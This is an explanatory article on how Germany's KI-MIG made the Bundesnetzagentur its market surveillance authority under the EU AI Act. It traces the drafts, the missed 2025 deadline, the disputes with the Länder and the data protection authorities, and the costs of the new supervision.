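# How Germany made the Bundesnetzagentur its market surveillance authority under the EU AI Act

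## What the AI Act required Germany to decide

The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal regulator of energy, telecommunications, post and railways, became the country's default market surveillance authority under the EU AI Act on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline of 2 August 2025. It enforces the Act wherever German law does not name another body.

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans some practices outright. Since 2 December 2026, for example, nobody may use AI to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The EU added this ban through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in the Official Journal of the European Union, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act imposes a longer and stricter set of duties on "high-risk"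 systems, which either are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device (Annex I), or serve a sensitive purpose, such as hiring or policing (Annex III). A third group of rules covers transparency, including how AI-generated images and text must be marked.

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so companies must obey it even without a national law. But it leaves most enforcement to authorities that each member state has to choose. Germany made its choice in the AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act (KI-MIG), the main part of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). That law appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette, on 28 July 2026 and took effect the next day.

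### The duty to name authorities

Under Article 70 of the AI Act, every member state must have a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, and may have several of each. It can create new bodies for these roles or give them to existing ones.

An outside organisation must assess certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. A notifying authority runs the procedures for assessing, designating and monitoring these organisations, according to the definition reproduced in *Section 2 National competent authorities* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A market surveillance authority deals with the AI systems themselves once they are on the market or in use. Each member state must also make one market surveillance authority its single point of contact. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur fills this role too. Its page *Single Point of Contact* describes the office as the sole German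 point of contact for the European Commission and for its counterparts in the other member states.

Article 70 lets each member state give all the work to one authority or divide it among many, "in accordance with the organisational needs of the Member State". The authorities must act independently, impartially and without bias. They must also have enough money, equipment and permanent staff, and the staff must between them understand AI technology, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, product safety and the relevant technical standards. Member states must review these requirements every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate.

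Article 70 requires member states to publish their authorities' contact details and submit the first report on their resources by 2 August 2025. The German government also read that date as the deadline for designating the authorities, and said so in its bill, which the Bundestag printed in March 2026 as *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*. The two readings have the same practical effect, because a state cannot publish the contact details of an authority it has not named.

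### What market surveillance consists of

The term "market surveillance authority" comes from product safety law. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 is the EU's general law on checking whether goods on sale comply with the rules, and Article 74 of the AI Act extends its references to products to include AI systems. A program that ranks job applicants therefore comes under much the same inspection regime as a household appliance.

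Under that regime, an authority can demand documents, technical specifications and information about the supply chain. It can open an investigation on its own initiative, inspect without warning, enter business premises, and obtain samples to test or take apart. If it finds a breach, it can order the company to fix the system. If the company does not, the authority can restrict the system, take it off the market or order a recall. The Digital Omnibus describes in some detail how the Commission's own officials, who use the same basic powers, may conduct an inspection. They may examine and copy books and data, question staff and record the answers, and seal rooms for as long as the inspection requires.

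Article 74 of the AI Act addresses difficulties in checking AI systems that ordinary products don't pose. Market surveillance authorities may carry out some of their checks remotely. Providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, must give them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, as far as the authority's task requires it. Access to source code is more restricted. The authority must make a reasoned request, must need the code to assess whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and must first have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation or found them insufficient.

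Most of these powers will see little use on high-risk systems for some time, because the Omnibus postponed the duties for those systems. It moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used for the sensitive purposes in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The reasons it gives include the late arrival of technical standards and the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities", which could refer to Germany, among other states.

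### The fines

Article 99 caps the fines that back up these orders, and member states set the rules under which an authority or a court imposes them. The amounts below come from *Chapter XII Penalties* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site that carries the amended text.

| Infringement | Maximum fine | Maximum for a company, if higher |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | €35 million | 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
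| Most other duties, including those of providers, importers, distributors and deployers (the users of a system), and the transparency rules | €15 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority or a testing body | €7.5 million | 1% of worldwide annual turnover |

For small and medium-sized companies, the ceiling is the lower of the two figures. A group with a turnover of €2 billion that uses a banned practice risks a fine of up to €140 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €700,000. The Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business definition, but only for the second and third rows of the table. For a mid-cap that uses a banned practice, the ceiling is still the higher figure.

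Article 99 also left member states to decide how far an authority may fine public bodies. This decision matters in Germany because its police forces, tax offices and social insurance funds could all use AI.

### How far the choice was already made

Article 70 alone would have let Germany assign the whole task to any suitable body. Article 74 removes much of that freedom through rules for individual sectors, some stricter than others.

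For products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, radio equipment and cableways, the default is the authority that already checks the product, so that an infusion pump, for example, does not need a second inspector who knows only its software. A member state may name another authority "in appropriate circumstances", provided it ensures coordination with the existing ones (paragraph 3). Keeping the existing structure means having a large number of authorities, particularly in Germany, where many product inspectors work for the 16 Länder, the federal states. Machinery was also on this list until the Omnibus moved it to Section B, where AI requirements are to apply to manufacturers through machinery law instead.

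A similar rule applies to finance. If a bank or insurer uses a high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services, the financial supervisor is the AI authority (paragraph 6), though a member state can again choose another authority if it ensures coordination (paragraph 7). The rule covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not a tool the bank uses to sort job applications, because that tool has no direct connection to its financial services.

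Paragraph 8 sets stricter rules for high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes, and for biometric systems used for those purposes. For these systems, the state must appoint either its data protection authorities or another authority designated under the same conditions as Articles 41 to 44 of Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. Those articles govern how a state sets up its data protection supervisors and keeps them independent, including from anyone's instructions. Unlike the other two paragraphs, paragraph 8 allows no exception, and the central question in the German dispute of 2026 was whether a body inside the Bundesnetzagentur could meet its requirements. The appointed authority must also not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity.

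Germany was still free to decide who would oversee high-risk AI in hiring, education and access to public services, and who would handle most enforcement of the bans and the transparency rules. No existing German authority was an obvious choice for all of this.

Germany could not assign the supervision of general-purpose AI models, the large models on which others build their products, because the Act gives the European Commission exclusive responsibility for it. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which the Act defines as a function of the Commission rather than a separate agency, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's page on *Article 75*. The Commission can fine providers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to the Commission's summary of *Article 101*.

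The AI Office also has sole charge of some finished systems. Under the European Commission's amended text of Article 75, these are systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot from the company that trained the model, while the German authorities supervise a recruitment tool that a Hamburg software firm builds on another company's model. Some systems in the first category remain under national supervision, including AI in Annex I products, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice. A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office, through its single point of contact, to take up the case, and the Office must answer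 within four months. This division of responsibility took effect on 27 July 2026, two days before the KI-MIG.

### The Bundesnetzagentur

Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur, a federal authority in Bonn that mainly regulates network industries. It sets the terms on which competitors may use power grids, telephone lines and railway tracks they do not own, and it supervises the postal market. It also had experience of market surveillance because it already checked radio equipment for compliance with EU product rules. Under Article 74(3), it would have become responsible for the AI in those devices whatever parliament decided about other AI systems.

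Since 2024 the Bundesnetzagentur has also housed Germany's Digital Services Coordinator, which oversees online platforms under the Digital Services Act and coordinates the other German authorities involved. This gave the agency a working example of the arrangement the AI Act would require, with one body as the country's contact for the EU and specialised authorities alongside it. EU law requires the coordinator to act in complete independence, although the agency that houses it is an ordinary part of the federal administration.

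The Bundesnetzagentur falls under the economics ministry, but according to the government's bill, part of the agency is under the "Fachaufsicht" of the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation, created in 2025. Fachaufsicht is supervision of the substance of an authority's decisions as well as their legality, and it normally includes the right to give instructions. This is routine in German administration, but it is harder to reconcile with the general independence that Article 70 requires. It is incompatible with the stricter standard for policing, migration, justice and elections unless the law removes the officials concerned from the ministry's control.

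### How a German bill becomes law

Naming the agency took a federal statute, and most such statutes begin in a ministry. Officials write a ministry draft (Referentenentwurf) and send it to other ministries, the Länder and interest groups for comment. The cabinet then adopts a revised version as the government's bill. The bill goes first to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder governments, which normally has six weeks to give an opinion. If the government marks a bill as particularly urgent, it can send the bill to the Bundestag after three weeks and forward the Bundesrat's opinion later. It marked the KI-MIG as particularly urgent, according to the Bundesrat's *Drucksache 97/26* (2026). The Bundestag debates the bill, sends it to committee, where most of the changes happen, and votes. The bill then returns to the Bundesrat. If it clears that stage, the federal president signs it and the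 gazette publishes it.

The Bundesrat's powers at the second stage depend on the type of bill. Bills on certain matters listed in the constitution, many of which affect the finances or administration of the Länder, need its consent and fail without a majority there. With any other bill, it can only object, and it must first call the mediation committee, a joint body of the two chambers that seeks a compromise. The Bundestag can then override the objection with a majority of its members, but it needs a two-thirds majority if the Bundesrat objected by two thirds.

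The KI-MIG was an objection bill, so the Länder, whose own inspectors would do a good part of the work, could delay it and bargain over it but not veto it. *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, refers to the Bundesrat's "consent" on 10 July 2026, but the enacting formula in the Bundesgesetzblatt names only the Bundestag and states that the Bundesrat's constitutional rights have been respected.

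## The drafts of 2024 and 2025 and the missed deadline

The first bill that would have made the Bundesnetzagentur the market surveillance authority never reached either chamber of parliament. The economics and justice ministries in Olaf Scholz's government drafted it together. Under a decree of December 2021, they had also jointly led the AI Act negotiations for Germany, according to members of the Bundestag whose questions the federal government answered in September 2024 (Bundesregierung, 2024).

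### The KIMÜG draft

The draft bill, known as KIMÜG (from the German for "AI Market Surveillance Act"), made the Bundesnetzagentur both market surveillance authority and notifying authority for everything it did not assign to another body. This covered most of Annex III, including AI in workplaces, schools and border control, as well as the bans and transparency rules wherever no specialised authority was in charge.

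The ministries made two large exceptions, both following the default in Article 74. They left products under Section A of Annex I to existing inspectors, and AI directly connected with financial services to financial supervisors. The Länder also kept their powers over the press and broadcasting.

The ministries planned an independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur, made up of the agency's president and two vice-presidents, for AI in policing, migration, justice and elections. They wanted the chamber to handle entire proceedings, including deciding whether to open them. It would not review individual uses of systems that identify people from recorded footage, because courts could already do that.

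Spreading product supervision over so many authorities created a staffing problem, since each would need people who understood AI. The ministries therefore planned a coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, which would lend expertise to the other authorities and push for consistent answers to shared legal questions. The agency would also accept complaints about any AI system and forward them, so that citizens did not have to work out who was responsible. It would run a regulatory sandbox (Reallabor), in which companies develop and test AI under a regulator's guidance. A company that wanted to test an Annex III system in real conditions would need the agency's approval, but would get it automatically if the agency did not reply within 30 days.

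The ministries had considered two other designs. A single authority for all AI products, possibly based on a treaty with the Länder, would have taken too long to set up for the August 2025 deadline. Leaving everything to the Länder would have put at risk the uniform application of the Act that companies needed.

The draft has no date on its title page. Its cost estimates rely on a finance ministry circular of 8 July 2024, and the file name of the copy on the University of Passau's website suggests mid-January 2025. The coalition broke up between those dates, on 6 November 2024, so the draft may have been written before or after that.

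The draft was unfinished. The ministries had not agreed how to share the Bundesnetzagentur's extra costs and had written "x:y" in place of the ratio. Officials had also left bracketed reminders to add figures for the Länder and for BaFin, the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority. They expected the agency to need 129 posts by 2027, three times the 43 in the cabinet's later bill.

### The end of the coalition

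On 6 November 2024 Scholz dismissed his finance minister, Christian Lindner, and Lindner's party, the FDP, left the government. The FDP had held the justice ministry, which shared responsibility for the bill with the Greens' economics ministry. Without the FDP, the SPD and the Greens had no majority in the Bundestag, and an election followed on 23 February 2025. The end of the coalition and the election delayed the law, according to *AI Act*, a report by the German technology news site heise online.

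Friedrich Merz's government took office in May 2025, less than three months before the deadline, and gave the bill to the new digital ministry under Karsten Wildberger. The KI-MIG later took five and a half months to get from the cabinet to entry into force, even though the government had marked it as particularly urgent, so Germany could hardly have met the deadline by then. But the change of government does not explain the whole delay. The new ministry took four months to produce a text that closely followed the old one, and the cabinet took another five to adopt a bill.

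### What the missed deadline meant

On 2 August 2025 Germany had no authority of either kind, and the digital ministry had not yet presented a bill. It is also unclear whether Germany had met an earlier deadline. Article 77 of the AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights demand the documentation of high-risk systems. Member states had to publish a list of these bodies by 2 November 2024, as Braun, Iglesias Keller and colleagues noted in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). When the digital ministry consulted on its draft in autumn 2025, the government of Hesse still could not tell whether the federation had named any.

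The bans in Article 5 had applied since 2 February 2025. They prohibit, among other things, certain ways of rating people by their social behaviour and most uses of AI to read employees' emotions at work. They were binding in Germany, but no authority there had a mandate to enforce them. The Act's fines became available on 2 August 2025, but only a designated authority could open a case and impose one. An employer in Munich that used AI that autumn to scan staff for frustration would have been breaking the law, but no AI regulator could have fined it. The employees could still have gone to court, and the data protection authorities could have stepped in if the scans also broke data protection law.

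This gap lasted until 29 July 2026. The Act itself created the first six months, because its bans applied before member states had to name their authorities. Germany's delay after that deadline added almost twelve months.

In the meantime, the Bundesnetzagentur could still give advice, which requires no special powers. In July 2025 it opened an AI service desk, an online help service aimed mainly at smaller companies. The agency could not demand documents or issue binding decisions under the AI Act.

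The delay also exposed Germany to infringement proceedings, through which the European Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice. Merz warned the president of the Bundesrat of this risk on 13 February 2026, in his covering letter to the cabinet's bill (Drucksache 97/26). His wording implies that the Commission had not yet opened a case, more than six months after the deadline. He added that the bill was urgent because companies and public bodies needed to know which authority was responsible in order to meet their own obligations.

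### The digital ministry's draft

The digital ministry's draft is dated 11 September 2025. The ministry presented it the next day, according to *New draft bill for the implementation of the AI Regulation* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Heuking. The draft introduced the name KI-MIG, which refers to promoting innovation as well as market surveillance, but it kept the structure of KIMÜG and long passages of its explanatory text.

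Some of the copied reasoning was out of date. The ministry again rejected a single authority for all AI systems on the ground that Germany could not set one up before the deadline, which had passed almost six weeks earlier. The cabinet repeated the argument in February 2026. Lack of time was a much weaker reason once Germany had missed the deadline, although a treaty with the Länder would certainly have lengthened the delay.

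The ministry made several changes. For finance, it replaced the general reference to supervisors with a list of 25 kinds of institution, from banks and insurers to crypto firms, whose high-risk AI BaFin would oversee. It assigned the notification of testing bodies for biometric systems to the future cybersecurity authority under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and in the meantime to the Federal Office for Information Security. It required the chamber to report to the Bundestag every year. It also exempted public bodies from fines; KIMÜG had no special rule on this.

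A separate section on innovation now listed guidance, training, studies and networking among the Bundesnetzagentur's tasks. Much of this had been the competence centre's job under KIMÜG. The ministry also promised to evaluate the whole structure within three years.

Several matters were still open. The budget section was blank. According to a bracketed note under the heading on fines, the rules might have to change because the Commission and the member states were discussing how to make penalties as uniform as possible. According to another note, the form of cooperation with the data protection authorities was still under review, and those authorities wanted a considerably larger role than cooperation.

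### Bundesnetzagentur or data protection authorities

Heise online reported that the federal and Länder data protection authorities, supported by their European counterparts, had claimed sole supervision of AI. This would also have given the Länder more influence, since each has its own data protection supervision. Others wanted a new authority.

The data protection authorities' claim had its strongest legal basis in Article 74(8), which lists them as one of the two options for supervising AI in policing, migration, justice and elections. At federal level the obvious candidate was the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI), whose office was already independent. If Germany had chosen the BfDI, it would not have had to build an independent chamber inside an agency that takes instructions from ministries.

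In the reasons attached to its draft, the digital ministry discussed the BfDI only as a candidate for these sensitive systems and did not answer the wider claim to all AI supervision. Its arguments against the BfDI came almost word for word from KIMÜG. The ministry argued that dividing responsibility would cause disputes over who was in charge and leave companies and public bodies with several points of contact. It added that different authorities might interpret the AI Act differently, because data protection authorities focus on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation. The Act also protects those rights, the ministry said, but aims above all at uniform market rules and legal certainty. Finally, it argued that the authorities would compete for scarce AI specialists and each have to build up the same skills.

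The staffing argument is the most convincing. Every extra authority needs its own experts, and the ministry was already worried about finding enough of them for the product inspectors. The argument against splitting supervision is weaker, because the draft already spread it over BaFin and many product inspectors and relied on the competence centre to keep them consistent. It is unclear why the centre could not have coordinated with one more federal authority. Police forces also already answered to data protection authorities for their handling of personal data, so for them the Bundesnetzagentur would be the additional point of contact.

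Braun and colleagues, most of them researchers at Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, which studies digitalisation and society, disputed the argument about product regulation. They read the AI Act as ranking fundamental rights and innovation equally, so that the weight of each depends on the provision. Article 74(8) covers a narrow group of systems that can be particularly damaging to people's rights, and for these they considered knowledge of fundamental rights more important than experience with products. They also disagreed that the BfDI deals only with rights, because its staff check how companies process and manage data, which includes a good deal of procedure.

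They recommended the BfDI for the Article 74(8) systems and wanted it involved in overseeing other sensitive uses, such as emotion recognition and surveillance at work. But they did not want it to replace the Bundesnetzagentur as the default authority. They welcomed the choice of an existing federal body that they considered independent. The Bundesnetzagentur's independence is open to question, because the digital ministry supervises part of the agency.

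### Objections from the Länder and from business

The objection that changed the bill most concerned federalism. Germany's constitution leaves most administration to the Länder and in principle keeps federal and Land administrations separate. The September draft did not distinguish between private and public users of AI, so a federal agency would have supervised AI in schools, universities and the immigration offices that issue residence permits, all of which the Länder run. Braun and colleagues inferred that the draft covered public bodies because it exempted them from fines, which would otherwise have been pointless. Drawing on earlier legal scholarship, they warned that the arrangement might be unconstitutional and advised against giving a federal authority this role.

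Hamburg raised the same problem in its response to the ministry. It said it was essential to respect the division of powers between the federation and the Länder and to involve the data protection authorities.

Braun and colleagues also doubted that the chamber met the conditions of EU law, since it had no budget of its own and no statute required its members to know data protection. They asked the ministry to specify what the chamber could decide, under what procedure, and how someone could appeal. The draft also had no specific rule on who would check the assessments of the effects on fundamental rights that some users of high-risk systems must carry out, so the task would mostly fall to the Bundesnetzagentur by default. If the agency kept this task, Braun and colleagues wanted it to set up a department with the necessary expertise.

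The DIHK, the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of industry and commerce, feared that companies would find the law hard to understand and apply. It asked for fast, competent and business-friendly supervision, and for rules that companies could follow without expensive outside advice. It first responded on 10 October 2025 and updated its position twice during the parliamentary phase (DIHK, 2026).

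### The cabinet decision of 11 February 2026

On 9 February, the Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), an independent council that checks the estimated costs of federal bills, gave its opinion on a version of the bill dated 5 February. The cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February, partly to avoid infringement proceedings, according to *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a briefing by the law firm Gleiss Lutz. Wildberger promised "lean AI supervision" and said the government was not building "an additional bloated authority", heise online reported.

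The table shows how the main provisions developed.

| | KIMÜG | Ministry draft, September 2025 | Cabinet bill, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the law | AI Market Surveillance Act | AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act (KI-MIG) | KI-MIG |
| Default authority | Bundesnetzagentur, for surveillance and notification | Bundesnetzagentur, for surveillance and notification (except biometrics) | Bundesnetzagentur, for surveillance only |
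| Sector exceptions | Existing product inspectors; financial supervisors | Existing product inspectors; BaFin for high-risk AI in finance; other financial supervisors | As before, but BaFin's role covers all AI directly connected with regulated finance; special rules for federal tax authorities and media |
| Article 74(8) systems | Chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur | Same chamber, with an annual report to the Bundestag | Same chamber, but not for AI used by Länder authorities |
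| Länder bodies that use AI | No separate rule | No separate rule | Supervision by authorities under Land law |
| Promoting innovation | One sandbox; guidance and training | At least one sandbox; guidance, training, studies and networking | Also advice to public bodies on individual systems, and priority sandbox access for research institutions |

The cabinet's bill met the main demand of the Länder. Authorities chosen under Land law would supervise any AI that a Land's own public bodies developed or used, including the sensitive systems. Most German police officers work for a Land, so the chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur lost much of the oversight of police AI that the drafters had designed it for.

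The cabinet also made exceptions for the media and the tax authorities. Authorities under Land law would oversee AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspected a federal tax authority of breaking the AI Act, it could act only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two did not agree within a period the agency set, the ministry would take over the case, although it is the tax authority's superior.

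Less visibly, the cabinet version also dropped the September clause that had made the Bundesnetzagentur the notifying authority wherever no existing structure was available. Under the new wording, the agency would notify testing bodies only where product law already gave it that task. The cabinet's explanatory text still described the broader role, and heise online reported it as part of the plan.

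The government still argued against splitting responsibilities, and it strengthened another argument by describing the designation as part of a wider plan to concentrate digital regulation in Bonn. Under this plan, the Bundesnetzagentur would also enforce the Data Act, the EU's law on access to data from connected products. This made the agency a more natural default authority, but it was a weaker reason to keep the BfDI from supervising the sensitive systems, since a police force in Bavaria and the Federal Police would now have different AI supervisors anyway.

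## The bill in parliament, February to July 2026

The Bundestag and the Bundesrat worked on the bill at the same time because the government had marked it as particularly urgent. On 25 February, the Bundestag's digital committee decided to hold a public hearing, twelve days before Merz formally sent the bill to the Bundestag. The first reading took place on 20 March and the hearing on 23 March. The Bundesrat adopted its opinion on 27 March, and the government replied on 1 April. The committee finished its work ten weeks later, on 10 June. The Bundestag passed the bill the next evening, and the Bundesrat let it through on 10 July.

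The arguments in these months were mainly about whether the AI market surveillance chamber was independent enough and whether the bill spread supervision across too many authorities.

### The hearing

The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) names the ten experts the committee heard. Klaus Müller, president of the Bundesnetzagentur, and Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the BfDI, headed the two candidates for supervising the sensitive systems. Müller would also chair the new chamber. Claudia Plattner represented the Federal Office for Information Security. The other seven came from the federation of consumer organisations, the NGO AlgorithmWatch, the digital industry association Bitkom, the KI Bundesverband (an association of German AI companies), the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a research institute for public administration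 and a technical university. The committee's report refers readers to the video recording for what the experts said. The Greens complained afterwards that the coalition had taken up too little of their advice.

Two of the organisations also commented on the bill when it came to a vote in June. AlgorithmWatch criticised the lack of a mandatory transparency register for AI used by public authorities, according to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*. Critics also wanted an independent advisory board on AI. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), Bitkom welcomed the legal certainty for companies, but heise online reported that Bitkom also warned that different Länder could assess identical systems differently. The Bundesrat shared this concern.

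### Was the chamber independent enough?

Section 4 of the bill made the president of the Bundesnetzagentur the chamber's chair and the agency's two vice-presidents its other members. They decide by simple majority. The chair has the casting vote in a tie, which can only happen if a member is absent or abstains. The chamber has a secretariat and can use the agency's staff and equipment. While working for the chamber, employees answer only to its members. The chamber may not seek or accept instructions. Its first annual report to the Bundestag, covering 2026, is due by 31 March 2027.

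The government modelled the chamber on the ruling chambers (Spruchkammern) that already exist at the agency under other laws. It wanted the new chamber to draw on the agency's experience of market surveillance.

In the chamber's field, the Bundesnetzagentur would also assess certain high-risk systems before they are used. When police, immigration or asylum authorities want to put these systems into service, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the outside testing body, according to the explanatory text of the bill printed by the Bundestag. Independence becomes more important because the Bundesnetzagentur would later supervise the same systems it had assessed.

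The Bundesrat raised that question in its opinion, published with the government's reply in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026). It suspected that a chamber made up of Bundesnetzagentur members would not satisfy Article 74(8) of the AI Act, or the conditions that paragraph cites from Articles 41 to 44 of the EU directive on data protection in policing. It asked the government to check this again and involve the data protection authorities, so that Germany would avoid infringement proceedings. The Left objected that the same people would lead both the chamber and the agency. The Greens wanted to put the chamber in an independent office, on the model of the German law that implements the Digital Services Act.

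In a three-sentence reply, the government said that it had already examined the matter thoroughly and found no breach of EU law, and that the chamber, which acted "completely independently", met the conditions of the directive. It gave its reasons only in the bill's explanatory text, where it argued that the word "authority" has a broad meaning in EU law and that a body may be part of an existing institution as long as nobody can supervise it or give it instructions. It also pointed out that the federal president appoints the agency's president and vice-presidents, and that a statute governs their terms of office and the outside activities they must avoid.

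The objection is stronger on some of the directive's conditions than on others.

| Condition in the directive | What the bill provided | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| No outside influence or instructions | A ban in almost the same words | Met on paper |
| Appointment by parliament, government, head of state or an independent body | Appointment by the federal president | Met |
| No occupation incompatible with the office | Members also run the Bundesnetzagentur | Disputed |
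| Own staff, under the members' sole direction | Agency staff, under the members' sole direction while they work for the chamber | Partly met |
| A separate public annual budget, which may be part of the national budget | Access to the agency's resources | Doubtful |
| Members with expertise, particularly in data protection | No such requirement in section 4 | Doubtful |

Under these rules a minister cannot order the chamber to drop a case against the Federal Police. But the chamber's members also run an agency that answers to ministries, and the extra money for its AI work comes from the digital ministry's budget. The government reasonably wanted senior people in the chamber because of the rights at stake, but they also need to know about data protection.

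The EU's Court of Justice has also interpreted "complete independence" strictly under older data protection law. In 2012 it ruled against Austria, whose data protection commission was free from instructions. The commission's managing member was a federal official under supervision, and its office was inside the Federal Chancellery. The German arrangement differs in that the chamber's staff answer only to its members while they work for it. Even so, the ruling makes it hard to accept the government's view that such a body's place within the administration matters little.

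The coalition left section 4 unchanged. The Länder must meet the same conditions when they choose supervisors for their own police forces, but a Land can avoid the problem by naming its data protection authority, which Article 74(8) expressly allows.

### Were there too many authorities?

In autumn 2025 Hamburg insisted that the federation respect the powers of the Länder. The cabinet's bill did so by leaving the supervision of AI in Länder public bodies to authorities under Land law. In March 2026 the Bundesrat complained that this gave the Länder by far the larger area to supervise and too little help, and asked for as much central supervision as possible.

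The Bundesrat's most far-reaching request was that the government put the Bundesnetzagentur in charge of market surveillance for AI in products such as medical devices and toys, which Article 74(3) would have allowed. The Bundesrat considered the principle of "one authority, one product" mistaken here, because the federation and the Länder would both have to build up expertise in AI.

The government refused, arguing that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the machine or toy that contains it, so a single authority should assess both. Companies would also keep the inspectors they already knew, as many industries had asked. Where those inspectors lacked knowledge of AI, the coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur would help.

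This argument is good for products, since a fault in a medical device's software matters because of what the device then does to a patient. It is less convincing for the bans in Article 5. The Bundesrat wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to enforce these bans in every sector if it was not put in charge of all product-related AI. The government refused this too, because it wanted each company to deal with one authority for the bans, the high-risk rules and the transparency rules in its sector.

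The Bundesrat proposed that BaFin oversee all AI in the companies it supervises, including software for recruitment and internal management. The government replied that BaFin would have to build expertise far outside financial supervision, and that Article 74(6) covers only AI directly connected with financial services. A bank therefore has two AI supervisors, BaFin and the Bundesnetzagentur. The government expected few borderline cases and thought the authorities could settle them quickly.

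#### The constitution and the treaty option

The dispute over public bodies was harder to resolve because the government saw "considerable" constitutional objections to a federal agency supervising the AI of schools, police forces or town halls. It argued that the Länder have their own statehood. For the same reason, it rejected a one-year transition period before the Länder took responsibility, during which the default rule would have put the Bundesnetzagentur in charge.

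As a possible way round this, the Bundesrat proposed a clause that would let one or more Länder transfer their supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur, or to another federal authority, by treaty with the federation. In December 2025 the chancellor and the heads of the Länder governments had agreed to pool complicated administrative work, and had named the AI Act as a suitable case. The government replied that it was examining the proposal and would look at ways to centralise supervision as part of the December agreement. The coalition did not add the clause to the bill.

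The Länder were worried about tax software, for example, because under the bill up to 16 authorities could assess the same program and reach different conclusions. One Land develops a program on behalf of all the others, and the tax offices of all 16 use it. The Bundesrat proposed that the assessment by the developing Land's authority should also apply in the other Länder as long as they used the program unchanged. German tax law already takes this approach to data protection. The government said it was examining this proposal too, but the committee did not include it in its amendments.

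Under a more general version, known as "one checks for all", authorities would have recognised each other's assessments. The Bundesrat wanted the competence centre to study how to make this binding. The government answered that the constitution restricts the mixing of federal and Land administration, so the centre could advise a Land authority but not decide for it. The government had not yet determined whether the Länder could agree on such a system among themselves.

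The government admitted that different assessments of the same system could create legal uncertainty and that delays could hinder the police. Its constitutional argument explains why it would not impose federal supervision on the Länder, but not why the bill could not at least have offered them a treaty, unless the government thought a treaty would also be unconstitutional, which it did not say.

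### Costs and posts

The AfD said the bill would cost €49 million a year and create 43 new posts at the Bundesnetzagentur. Both figures match the version of the bill the Bundestag printed, but the €49 million is the cost for the whole public administration, not just the Bundesnetzagentur.

| | Each year | One-off |
|---|---|---|
| Federation | €15.898 million | €4.048 million |
| Länder, including local authorities | €33.099 million | €28,000 |
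| Total | €48.997 million | €4.076 million |

Of the 43 posts, 33.2 are for the new tasks and 9.8 for support functions. The government also planned 13 posts at the Federal Office for Information Security, eight at the central office for information technology in the security sector (ZITiS) and five at the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. The Bundesnetzagentur would need another €6.3 million a year for IT, the regulatory sandbox and the connection to the EU's database, plus a one-time €3 million for setup.

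The Länder would bear two thirds of the annual cost, and the Bundesrat did not believe the estimate. The estimated one-off cost of €28,000 amounts to €1,750 per Land, which is not much for setting up a new supervisory structure. The government based its figures on surveys in October 2025 and January 2026, which the Länder said they had too little time to answer. The government saw no concrete evidence of a mistake and noted that the Länder it had surveyed carried out 76.5% of the market surveillance done at Land level. That share makes the surveys a good basis for estimating the cost of product inspections, but a poor one for estimating the cost of supervising AI in public bodies, which the Länder had never done before.

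The Bundesrat also wanted the federation to cover the Länder's costs. The government refused because, under the constitution, whoever carries out a task normally pays for it, and the Länder carry out EU law as their own responsibility unless a federal law provides otherwise. The Länder therefore had to pay most of the costs under the same division of powers that protected them from federal supervision.

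### What the committee changed

On 10 June, the digital committee adopted a package of amendments from the CDU/CSU and SPD coalition. None moved supervision of products or Länder bodies to the Bundesnetzagentur, but several dealt with the risk that authorities would apply the AI Act differently.

The committee gave the competence centre a more active role. Under the cabinet's bill, the centre mainly gave expert help on request. The committee's changes also let it offer training, general information and non-binding recommendations on how to test AI systems whenever it thinks they are needed. The committee also provided for a federal-Länder committee on AI, which lets the market surveillance authorities discuss actual cases but cannot bind them.

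The cabinet had promised a review within three years, but only in the bill's explanatory text. The committee wrote that review into the law and added an earlier one, due within 18 months. The government must report to the Bundestag on both. The early review should show how well the authorities work together, but it will show little about how they handle high-risk systems, because it is due by the end of January 2028 and the duties for Annex III systems begin only in December 2027.

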